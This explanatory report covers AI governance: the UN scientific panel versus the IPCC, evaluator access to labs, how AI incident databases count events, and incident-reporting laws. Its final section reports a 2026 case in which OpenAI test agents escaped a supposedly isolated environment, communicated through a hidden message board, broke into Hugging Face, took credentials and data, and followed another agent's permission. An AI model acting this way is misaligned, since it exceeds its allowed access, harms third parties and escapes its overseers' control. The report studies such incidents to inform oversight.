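Governments have a much larger role in the IPCC, which has 195 member countries. They decide whether to prepare a report, and agree its outline, schedule and budget. Under the IPCC's current procedures (IPCC, 2013), governments and observer organisations propose authors, and an elected bureau selects them. Other experts review the first draft, normally over eight weeks, and then experts and governments review the second. A full assessment can involve 782 authors, 66,000 papers and almost 200,000 review comments.

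Governments then endorse the result at three levels of detail, which the IPCC (2024) calls acceptance, adoption and approval:

- They accept the full report as a balanced account, without discussing its wording.
- They adopt the longer part of the synthesis report section by section.
- They approve each summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, in a meeting with the scientists who wrote it.

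The scientists attend to make sure that no change contradicts the underlying chapters. If the approved summary and a chapter still don't match, the authors may adjust the chapter, but they must list the changes in writing.

The main benefit of having governments approve a summary is authority, because a government that has agreed to every sentence will find it awkward to dispute the science at the next climate negotiation. Mach, Freeman and colleagues, who analysed how summaries change during approval, describe the result as "joint ownership" of current knowledge by scientists and governments. They also found that approval generally lengthens summaries, by at least 17%.

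Government delegates to the IPCC can also remove material. Carbon Brief's *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* recounts that in 2014, delegates could not agree on material about what drives differences in emissions between countries, and because time was short, they cut it. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the summary of the latest synthesis report.

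But determined opposition from governments doesn't always succeed. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil objected to the carbon budget, the idea that a given level of warming corresponds to a fixed total of emissions. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the concept entered the reports, describes it as the last part of that year's summary to be approved. The scientists had expected resistance and prepared the underlying chapter with it in mind.

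People disagree about whether this editing makes the text clearer. The IPCC says that line-by-line discussion makes statements as direct and clear as possible. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on the experience of an IPCC lead author, argues that writers may avoid clear statements after several rounds of critical comments. Approval by a delegation also doesn't mean that other politicians absorb the message. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* found that British legislators misjudged how soon global emissions need to peak, although their government had approved the summaries.

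The biggest drawback of involving governments is delay. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years by Oweke's count, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported in April that governments had failed at five sessions in a row to agree on delivery dates for the current cycle's reports. Some wanted the reports in 2028, in time for a UN review of climate action. Citing another account of the talks, Carbon Brief reported that China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia wanted a longer timetable, arguing that developing countries need more time to review drafts.

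Long meetings also weaken the equal say that consensus is supposed to protect. One IPCC session in China overran by more than 30 hours, and many delegations from small islands and the poorest countries had to leave before the final decisions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after most difficult meeting in China*.

That would be too slow for AI. Even at the slower of the growth rates that METR's data suggest, the tasks that agents can complete would become about 380 times longer in five years. Requiring consensus would also have given the opponents of the UN Panel far more power. The United States and Paraguay lost the Assembly vote by 117 to 2, but either could have held up any sentence about American companies in a line-by-line approval.

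### One report or two?

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single report could have both the IPCC's political weight and the speed that AI requires. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment came out in August 2024, a month before governments agreed to create the Panel. It grew out of a workshop held with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University.

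Their argument rests on several conflicts between goals. A narrow report on the dangers of advanced AI would lose the support of countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, while a broad one would be slower and give governments more to disagree about. Peer review makes evidence more reliable, but the newest evidence is often unreviewed or belongs to companies. Scientists can work quickly and candidly without governments, but governments pay more attention to findings they helped write.

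Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would publish a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved, much as they are in the IPCC. A separate group of independent academics would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. The two groups could share advisers and sign a formal agreement, but they would publish on independent schedules so that a dispute over one report would not delay the other.

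None of the three possible hosts they examined for the faster report was ideal:

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council, a non-governmental body that coordinates scientific organisations | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

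The two reports that now exist are not the pair that Pouget and colleagues had in mind. The International AI Safety Report roughly fits their description of the faster one, but for the UN, governments chose a design that the paper had advised against, in which scientists write under the UN's name without governments taking part. Pouget and colleagues feared that such a panel would dilute the material on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The first fear looks misplaced so far, since the Panel devoted its first brief to escaped agents. It is too early to judge the second.

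One argument against splitting is that there are so few experts that the two groups already share some. Splitting also lets a government that dislikes a finding in one report quote the other, and officials in small countries have to keep up with both.

A single organisation could separate the two kinds of work internally. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a council of 40 member states, a separate committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, and four working groups. Pouget and colleagues conceded that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

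For now, keeping both seems sensible. The IPCC's deadlock over dates suggests that a yearly report that governments cannot delay is worth some duplication. Nobody is producing the slower report that governments would help to write.

### The balance between science and politics

Oweke thinks this gap could hurt the Panel. He argues that a scientific body that advises governments needs credibility, which comes from rigour and freedom from interference, and political legitimacy, which comes from governments feeling that it understands their circumstances. Too much government involvement damages its credibility, but complete isolation from governments damages its legitimacy.

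Negotiators disagreed about how independent the Panel should be from governments. Developing countries wanted a limited link through which governments could guide its administration, and a bigger say in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed on limiting the influence of large technology companies. The richer countries largely got their way, so Oweke argues that the Panel must earn legitimacy through open procedures, careful selection of evidence and a range of perspectives in its reports. He also notes that thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

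The best reply is that governments can recognise a report without editing it. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation has worked this way for decades. Governments give it data and review its drafts but do not approve them, and the General Assembly then passes resolutions acknowledging the results. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this would transfer to AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee does not address the technology's economic benefits. Even so, the Assembly could acknowledge the Panel's reports in the same way without gaining control over their wording. That wouldn't satisfy countries that wanted a say in choosing the questions, and their demand for one is the stronger part of Oweke's case.

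### The argument over the definition of AI

A panel can also favour an industry without any donor or employer asking it to. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, finds this in the Panel's definition of AI, which he compares with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the European Union restored the word "designed" in its 2024 AI Act. The Panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", but doesn't mention a designer or where the objectives come from.

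Salvaggio argues that policies based on this language will have the same blind spot. He connects the wording to Bengio's warnings about AI systems that act in ways their designers don't anticipate. He thinks such warnings help the industry by advertising how powerful its products are. Tucker and colleagues make a milder version of the argument, saying that the report's emphasis on frontier AI resembles the research agendas of the Panel's most prominent members and that the Panel never explained how it ranked its topics.

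In the Panel's defence, a definition only has to establish which systems count as AI. Other passages can deal with responsibility, as they do repeatedly in the July report. The Panel wrote that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that those firms therefore make many decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage naming design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm.

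Restoring "human-defined objectives" could let a company argue that an agent fell outside the definition if it pursued a goal that nobody had given it. Adding the word "designed" would not create this risk and would meet much of Salvaggio's objection. His complaint about the phrase "learn from experience" is also fair, since it makes training on data that a company selected sound like something the system does by itself.

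### Who controls the evidence

Independence from companies is hardest to achieve where the companies hold the evidence. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel warns about developers assessing themselves but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, including benchmark scores and the doubling time for the length of tasks agents can complete. The last example is a little unfair, because METR, not a developer, produced that estimate. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the Panel should explain how it corrects for where its evidence comes from.

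Older UN systems offer only partial help. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of United Nations University sorts them by who collects the data and who analyses it:

| Who collects the data | Who analyses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The UN | The UN, for the whole world | Climate change |
| The UN | The UN, country by country | Monitoring of food shortages |
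| National bodies | National bodies first, then the UN | Epidemics, aviation and nuclear safety |
| The UN | National bodies | Open data portals |

In each arrangement a public body collects the data. But for frontier AI, much of the important information never leaves the developer, and a national office without access to it cannot pass it on to the UN. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries receive confidential data from companies, then combine and anonymise it for scientists. They thought AI safety institutes could fill this role, and that reporting requirements and some legal protection might encourage companies to report accurately.

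In late 2026 two companies gave outside evaluators access on terms the companies set. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

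This is much more than the UN Panel can get. The Panel noted in July that one promising method, which uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest, needs access that outsiders have only if a company grants it. Evaluators inside a company are far better placed to try such methods on its unreleased models.

However, the evaluators do worse than the Panel on the test of appointment. The company being examined agrees to who comes in and what they may look at, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiners or turn them away, because the law gives them access. The right to redact also matters, because a reader outside the company would have trouble telling whether a narrow redaction protects a trade secret or removes the technical detail that another government needs to check its own systems.

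The two arrangements could still support each other. The Panel may consult outside experts informally, so it could ask METR to brief its members on what the published reports mean, as far as METR's agreements allow. It could also record, for each major finding, whether the evidence came from a developer, from an evaluator with the developer's permission, or from someone who needed no permission. This would take few resources and no new powers. Getting evidence from a company that refuses all access would require a law, which only governments can make.

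## How are today's AI incident databases built, and what can their numbers show?

Few laws require companies to tell the public when an AI system fails, so most public records of AI incidents begin with a news story. The two best-known databases are the AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Human editors decide what goes into the AI Incident Database and give each incident a number. Its *Large language model developers* page shows that the numbers had reached at least 1783 by early December 2026. The OECD's monitor collects news automatically, and its home page, *AIM*, showed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in the same week.

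The OECD's total is about eleven times larger, mainly because the two databases collect and count events differently. Neither total is an estimate of how many AI incidents have happened worldwide.

### The AI Incident Database

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes two models for the AI Incident Database, which McGregor founded. One is aviation, where investigators study accidents and near-accidents and file their reports in a searchable archive. The other is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system in cybersecurity, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it the same way. McGregor wanted an archive of AI failures with a permanent number for each one.

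The database is meant for people who are about to release a product and want to know what could go wrong. McGregor gives the example of a social network planning to add automatic translation. A search for "translate" would turn up the case of a man who was arrested because his post saying "good morning" was mistranslated as "attack them". The company could then label its translations as machine-made.

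An entry starts when someone submits a link to a published report, along with its source, author and date. Editors then check whether the event qualifies. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that an event qualifies if someone alleges that an AI system was involved in harming people, property or the environment, or in nearly doing so. The editors therefore count near misses as incidents, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, while the OECD's definitions treat near misses as hazards. Dangers that have not yet led to any event go into a separate category called "issues".

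Editors next group all the reports about one event under a single incident number. Incident 3, for example, covers the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes and had 18 reports when McGregor wrote about it. Grouping ensures that an event with many reports is counted only once. It also preserves disagreements between reports, such as how far the technology or the people were at fault for the crashes. New reports can arrive long after editors create an entry, and someone has to match them to the right incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would suggest matches to the editors.

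Outside groups can then classify the incidents. McGregor left this to others because the database began at the Partnership on AI, whose corporate and nonprofit members often disagreed, so he let competing classifications sit side by side. Two are prominent:

- Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights.
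- The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme covers what the system was for, how it worked and why it failed. Annotators mark each answer as known or only potential.

By 2024, annotators had applied the first scheme to 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents and the second to 188, so a chart of harm types based on either scheme would have left out most incidents. Paeth and colleagues also found that annotators classified the same event differently, partly because of their cultural and personal backgrounds, and that clearer definitions reduced this variation but did not remove it.

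### How editors' choices change the count

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database records the scandal as one incident, though it could have recorded one for each family. Paeth and colleagues point out that the incident has no clear start, because nobody knows exactly when the faulty components came into use, and no clear end, because many children went into foster care.

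The database also gives a single date, 11 July 2026, for the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, although the UN Panel describes activity that lasted from May to July.

Editors sometimes want to split an event into separate entries but cannot. One entry covers an American investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, because reports on such investigations often lack the details needed to tell the crashes apart. Other Tesla crashes have their own entries. For repeated failures, the editors proposed recording "variants", which involve the same cause and system as a known incident and a similar harm. They cannot record every chatbot error this way, because a chatbot that gave dangerous advice in one conversation in a million would produce a thousand cases in a billion conversations.

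Other harms are standing conditions, meaning continuing harms spread over many people, with no single event that marks their start or end. For example, YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed, though the effect on public debate may be serious. The editors include these cases but consider them the hardest to compare with others.

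Better reporting would solve only part of this problem. Editors working from news stories rarely know which version of a model was involved or how many people it affected. Developers and users know more, but Paeth and colleagues note that their logs may be poor or lost. Nobody can directly observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

### The OECD's monitor

The OECD gave most of the editors' work to software. OECD documentation describes a process that has run daily since November 2024:

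1. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD takes the groups tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same models classify the individual articles, and the most common label wins. If a group looks like an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard.
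4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and adds labels such as country, type of harm and severity. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by each outlet's popularity in its own country.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini checks whether any of them covers the same event. If none does, the system creates a new entry.

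The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days. The OECD warns that later articles may appear as separate events, so a long-running story could count more than once.

Perset and colleagues describe the monitor's severity label as mostly about physical harm, with values such as hazard, injury and death. These values are adequate for a car crash, but they do little to distinguish a small fraud from a huge one.

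Recent entries illustrate the method's weaknesses. In early December 2026, the OECD monitor's software had classified 11 of its 17 most recent entries, all dated 4 or 5 December, as hazards. Three of those hazards were warnings by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, the AI investor Jaan Tallinn and Bill Gates. Another was Tesla's plan to offer self-driving worldwide by 2027. A warning can be useful evidence, but it is odd to count one in the same total as an injury.

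Five of the 17 entries concerned the fear that AI will break encryption. Two of these covered the same fall in Bitcoin's price to below $50,000, and the matching step should have combined them. Another entry described a romance scam against an 81-year-old man in Taiwan, which bank staff and police stopped before he lost any money. The software labelled it an incident, although it would count as a hazard under the OECD's own definitions. One entry covered AI-enabled fraud that costs Brazil up to 57.8 billion reais a year, and another covered a single South Korean student who cheated in exams.

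The OECD monitor's total is also unstable. It was about 17,629 entries when the newest entry was dated 14 September 2026, but about 17,048 when the newest was dated 16 September. This may be because the OECD has been reclassifying its older entries with the current method, which could remove or merge some of them. The earlier method used different software and a looser definition of an incident. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, an incident was then any event that "might or might not lead to harm". A graph that spans the change of method in November 2024 could therefore show a rise or fall that doesn't reflect a real change in the number of incidents.

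### Two other collections

The AI Incident Tracker, associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses a language model to reclassify incidents in the AI Incident Database and doesn't look for incidents itself. According to a description on the AI Incident Database site, the model first summarises an incident and assigns it a type of risk and a cause, then rates the severity of each harm in a separate step.

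This makes it easy to apply a new classification to every old incident. The *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025) did so when it replaced a 0-to-10 severity scale with a 1-to-5 scale. But one model's misjudgements can affect the whole collection, and TIME reported that the researchers had not yet fully validated the approach.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works more like the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes both as free collections of hundreds of cases, mostly from the general and trade press, to which the public submits reports for editors to review. As its name indicates, AIAAIC also covers controversies, which need not involve harm. The four collections draw on much of the same journalism, so their agreement about a trend is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent sources would be.

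### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD's common reporting format has 29 fields in eight groups. Perset and colleagues chose 10 because they appeared in at least three of the four schemes they compared, and added the other 19 to supply missing details, many of them technical.

The table below applies the format to a 5 December 2026 entry in the OECD's monitor. According to the entry, the owner of a fabric brand in Ho Chi Minh City used ChatGPT and other AI tools to copy and alter a designer's copyrighted patterns, then produced and sold the results. Some of the table's answers come from the monitor's labels, and others follow from the entry's text.

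| Group and number of fields | What the fields cover | The Vietnamese case |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (9) | Title, description, AI's link to the incident, submitter, date of first occurrence, country, evidence, system, developer or deployer | AI-copied fabric designs; intentional misuse; no submitter, because software found the story; Vietnam; news reports; ChatGPT and other tools; OpenAI as ChatGPT's developer. Missing: date of the first copying, version of ChatGPT |
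| Harm details (4) | Severity, type of harm, amount of harm, wrongful use | Incident; economic harm and violation of rights; wrongful use. Missing: amount of compensation demanded |
| People and planet (3) | Who was affected, effect on rights, relevant OECD principles | Workers; intellectual property rights; respect for human rights, and safety |
| Economic context (4) | Industry, business function, critical infrastructure, how widely the system is in use | Consumer products and the arts; research and development; no infrastructure. Missing: how widely the system is in use |
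| Data and input (1) | Link to training data | None reported |
| AI model (3) | Link to the model, usage rights, interaction between AI systems | No link to the model or to interaction reported. Missing: usage rights |
| Task and output (2) | The system's task, its highest level of autonomy | Content generation. Missing: autonomy, though probably the lowest level, since a person acted on the output |
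| Other information (3) | Action taken, steps to reproduce the incident, anything else | Legal action against the brand's owner. Missing: steps to reproduce |

Some of the answers are debatable. The designer is a "worker" only in a broad sense, and it isn't obvious what the case has to do with safety. In the monitor's explanation, the AI system's involvement is "direct", but Perset and colleagues class intentional misuse as an indirect link. Two careful people could answer differently, and a count of only the "direct" cases would then depend on whose answers were used.

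The user or the developer would know most of the missing details, such as the model's version or how to reproduce what it did, while a journalist might not. These details matter little in a copyright dispute, but if an agent escaped from a test environment, other countries would need them to check whether their own systems were exposed.

Submitters must give only a title, a description, the severity, the type of harm, the AI system's part in the event, evidence and information about themselves. Surprisingly, they do not have to give the date, the country, the name of the system or the company behind it. Perset and colleagues wanted a short list to make reporting easier, and someone harmed by a system may not know its name. But an office that receives a report with no country or system cannot easily tell whom to alert. The framework lets each authority make more fields mandatory, and it would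 be sensible to require the country and system when the submitter knows them.

### The 2026 study of media trends

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) uses the monitor's data to track how press attention moves between 14 themes, including synthetic media (such as deepfakes), child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and some receive attention intermittently.

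All three patterns describe shares of reports, which can move in the opposite direction to the number of reports. If a theme accounted for 100 of 1,000 reports in one year and 150 of 3,000 in the next, its share would halve from 10% to 5%, even though its number of reports rose by half. A health ministry that saw its theme in the declining group would be wrong to conclude that AI was harming fewer patients.

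An intermittent pattern is also hard to interpret, because a burst of stories about chatbots and children might follow a new kind of harm or a court case about something that happened two years earlier. The study is good evidence of what the public and politicians have been hearing about, which helps explain which risks get political attention.

The OECD gives a similar statistic on the monitor's home page, where it notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using a share partly corrects for the growth in AI coverage. But the share would also fall in a year with many stories about stock prices and data centres, even if AI systems had become no safer.

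### Where the editors looked

The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) warns against treating such figures as a measure of how often harm occurs, because they partly reflect what he and his colleagues researched.

Atherton's main example is Kosovo, where manipulated videos around an election led him to read the local press and work backwards through older stories. As a result, 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. They include 14 of the batch's 25 incidents categorised as political influence operations. Other countries might have just as many political deepfakes that nobody has looked for, so the totals alone don't show that Kosovo is a world centre for them.

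The dates can mislead in a similar way. About a third of the 148 incidents happened before 2026, some as early as 2020. A graph of incidents by date of entry therefore partly shows when editors had time to add old incidents. A graph by date of occurrence avoids this, but its most recent years will always look too low because editors are still adding incidents from those years.

The local searches also produced some of the database's most useful evidence. Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 describes apparently AI-generated or manipulated advertisements in Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria that used the faces of doctors, journalists and other locally known people to sell dubious health products. The same kind of fraud had crossed borders, using people who were trusted in each place. Officials in one country might have seen only a single fake doctor, but the cases were recorded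 in a way that made them easy to compare, so the pattern could be found without rates or totals.

The OECD's monitor has a different geographical bias. It covers far more stories than a few editors could read, and its summaries have some balance because it chooses leading outlets in each country. But it depends on which outlets Event Registry follows, and it can more easily miss small local newspapers and fact-checking sites. Both databases also miss harms that never become news, such as an employer rejecting job applicants because of a faulty AI score.

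### Why more incidents can mean a lower rate

Even with perfect coverage, a count of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous to use. For that, researchers also need to know how much people use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that incidents double while use grows fivefold:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI systems | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Reported incidents | 1,000 | 2,000 |
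| Reported incidents per billion uses | 100 | 40 |

A headline could truthfully report that AI incidents had doubled, although the reported rate had fallen by 60%. But the reported rate is not the true one either, because journalists and databases catch only some of the harm. If *U* is the number of uses, *h* the number of harmful events per use and *p* the share of those events that reach the database, then the number of reported incidents is

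*R* = *U* × *h* × *p*

The databases give *R*. Regulators want to know *h*, but calculating it also requires *U* and *p*, and nobody has good worldwide figures for either.

Small changes in *p* can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 10% of harmful events reached the database in the first year. The true number would be 10,000, or 1,000 per billion uses. By the second year, the share might fall because editors considered deepfake scams too common to report. If it fell to 5%, the 2,000 incidents recorded that year would represent 40,000 harmful events, or 800 per billion uses, and the true rate would have fallen by a fifth. If it fell to 2%, the same 2,000 incidents would represent 100,000 harmful events, or 2,000 per billion uses, and the true rate would have doubled.

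The number of harmful events can rise even as the rate falls. In the 5% case, each use is safer, but there are four times as many harmful events, and the police, hospitals and courts have to deal with all of them. Agencies need the total to plan their staffing and the rate to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell.

Aviation can measure its progress on safety because it has figures for both deaths and distance traveled. McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths since 1970, adjusted for the distance passengers travel. Airlines know how far they fly, and a fatal airline crash rarely goes unnoticed. Self-driving taxis are probably the closest AI equivalent, since their operators can count the miles and a collision usually leaves evidence.

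Incident rates are harder to estimate for chatbots. Developers could publish the number of conversations, but researchers would still have to estimate how many harms never reach a journalist or an editor. Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem with sick people who never see a doctor. According to TIME, Simon Mylius, the researcher behind the MIT tracker's classification, is working with the AI Incident Database and the AI governance group at Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit, to adapt disease surveillance methods for interpreting incident data.

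## Who must report AI incidents today, and what did the incidents of 2026 show?

A few governments legally require AI companies to report certain incidents. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union (EU) had such a requirement for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since passed similar laws. But no EU or American law clearly required a company to report the break-ins that AI agents carried out in the summer of 2026. Outsiders mostly learned of them because a company chose to disclose them, or because a victim or journalist disclosed them first.

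### The duties

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | To whom | How fast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident" | The national authority where it happened | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Probably no practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
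| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, the police or another suitable authority | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
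| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident", defined as in California | State authorities | 72 hours | Both start at the beginning of 2027 |
| White House demand | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Federal officials | Immediately | Announced in October 2026; officials are still designing the procedure |
| Practices from three US federal agencies | Developers that train and test advanced agents | A "control incident" or a near miss | The three agencies | No legal deadline | Voluntary |

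The two EU duties share a definition. In the text quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This is close to the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident. It doesn't mention cybersecurity, so a break-in counts only if it also causes one of these harms.

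Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for hiring and credit scoring. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gives its start date as August 2026, which was the Act's original timetable, but the EU has since postponed its high-risk rules. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for another duty, assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. Article 73 depends on the same legal category, so it will probably have little effect before then.

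Article 55 sets no fixed deadline for reporting. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes its requirement that providers "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines: two days for disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The code treats a cybersecurity breach as reportable although the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't list one, and this mismatch became important in July.

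The American state laws set a higher bar. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI compared them after the first break-in became public. As Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain, all three define a critical safety incident identically. It must fall into one of four categories:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
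- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or that damage exceeds $1 billion
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is harmed, and it applies only when several conditions are met at once. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether a model was being deceptive, or whether risk has risen, until after the investigation that the report is supposed to prompt.

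Reports under the California law also contain little information and are not shared widely. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a report must give the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. The state may share the report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The law does not list foreign governments, so a report about an agent that had broken into an Australian system would not automatically reach Australia. The public cannot obtain reports through records requests, and according to CalMatters (2025), even the governor and legislators may receive versions that omit details companies call trade secrets. The state will publish an annual summary from 2027.

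The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to give the state confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This could prove more useful than the other provisions because the models that caused the most trouble in 2026 were internal ones. But the summaries cover expected risks, so they are a poor substitute for accounts of what happened.

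### The federal steps of autumn 2026

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the US government acted in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken several unintended actions during testing. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for doing so. The next day, the National Security Agency, the cyber defence agency CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary practices.

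The agencies introduced the term "super intelligence control incident". It means that an agent took significant actions that nobody instructed, and that these actions compromised the limits its operator set on the task or on how far the agent could act without human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's hidden instructions were the main cause. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

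The agencies also ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause, and strengthen controls before restarting a system. These requests fit the events of 2026 far better than the state laws do, but no company has to follow them. They could become more important if California accepts compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own, a power described in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

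No federal statute clearly supports the White House demand, and criminal law is of little help. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. Prosecutors have no obvious person to charge when an agent does something nobody asked for.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it kept the agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

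OpenAI's technical report, which the company published on 26 August, makes it possible to reconstruct who knew what:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a makeshift message board, through which agents that were supposed to work separately could communicate, and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
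- **5 July:** Agents had overloaded an internal service, and responders found that agents had also gained control of it. They repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not yet know whose agent it was.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- **19 and 20 July:** A new alarm led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it compared evidence with Hugging Face, realised that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so.
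- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI disclosed the connection within about a day of discovering it, faster than any of the laws would have required. The earlier delay did more harm, because staff had seen part of the problem three times before the attack, and each time the agents could carry on or start again.

OpenAI (2026) called the event an unprecedented cyber incident in its first public statement. A week later, it added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it would notify the owners of those services directly.

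OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also adopted goals from one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent gave it permission.

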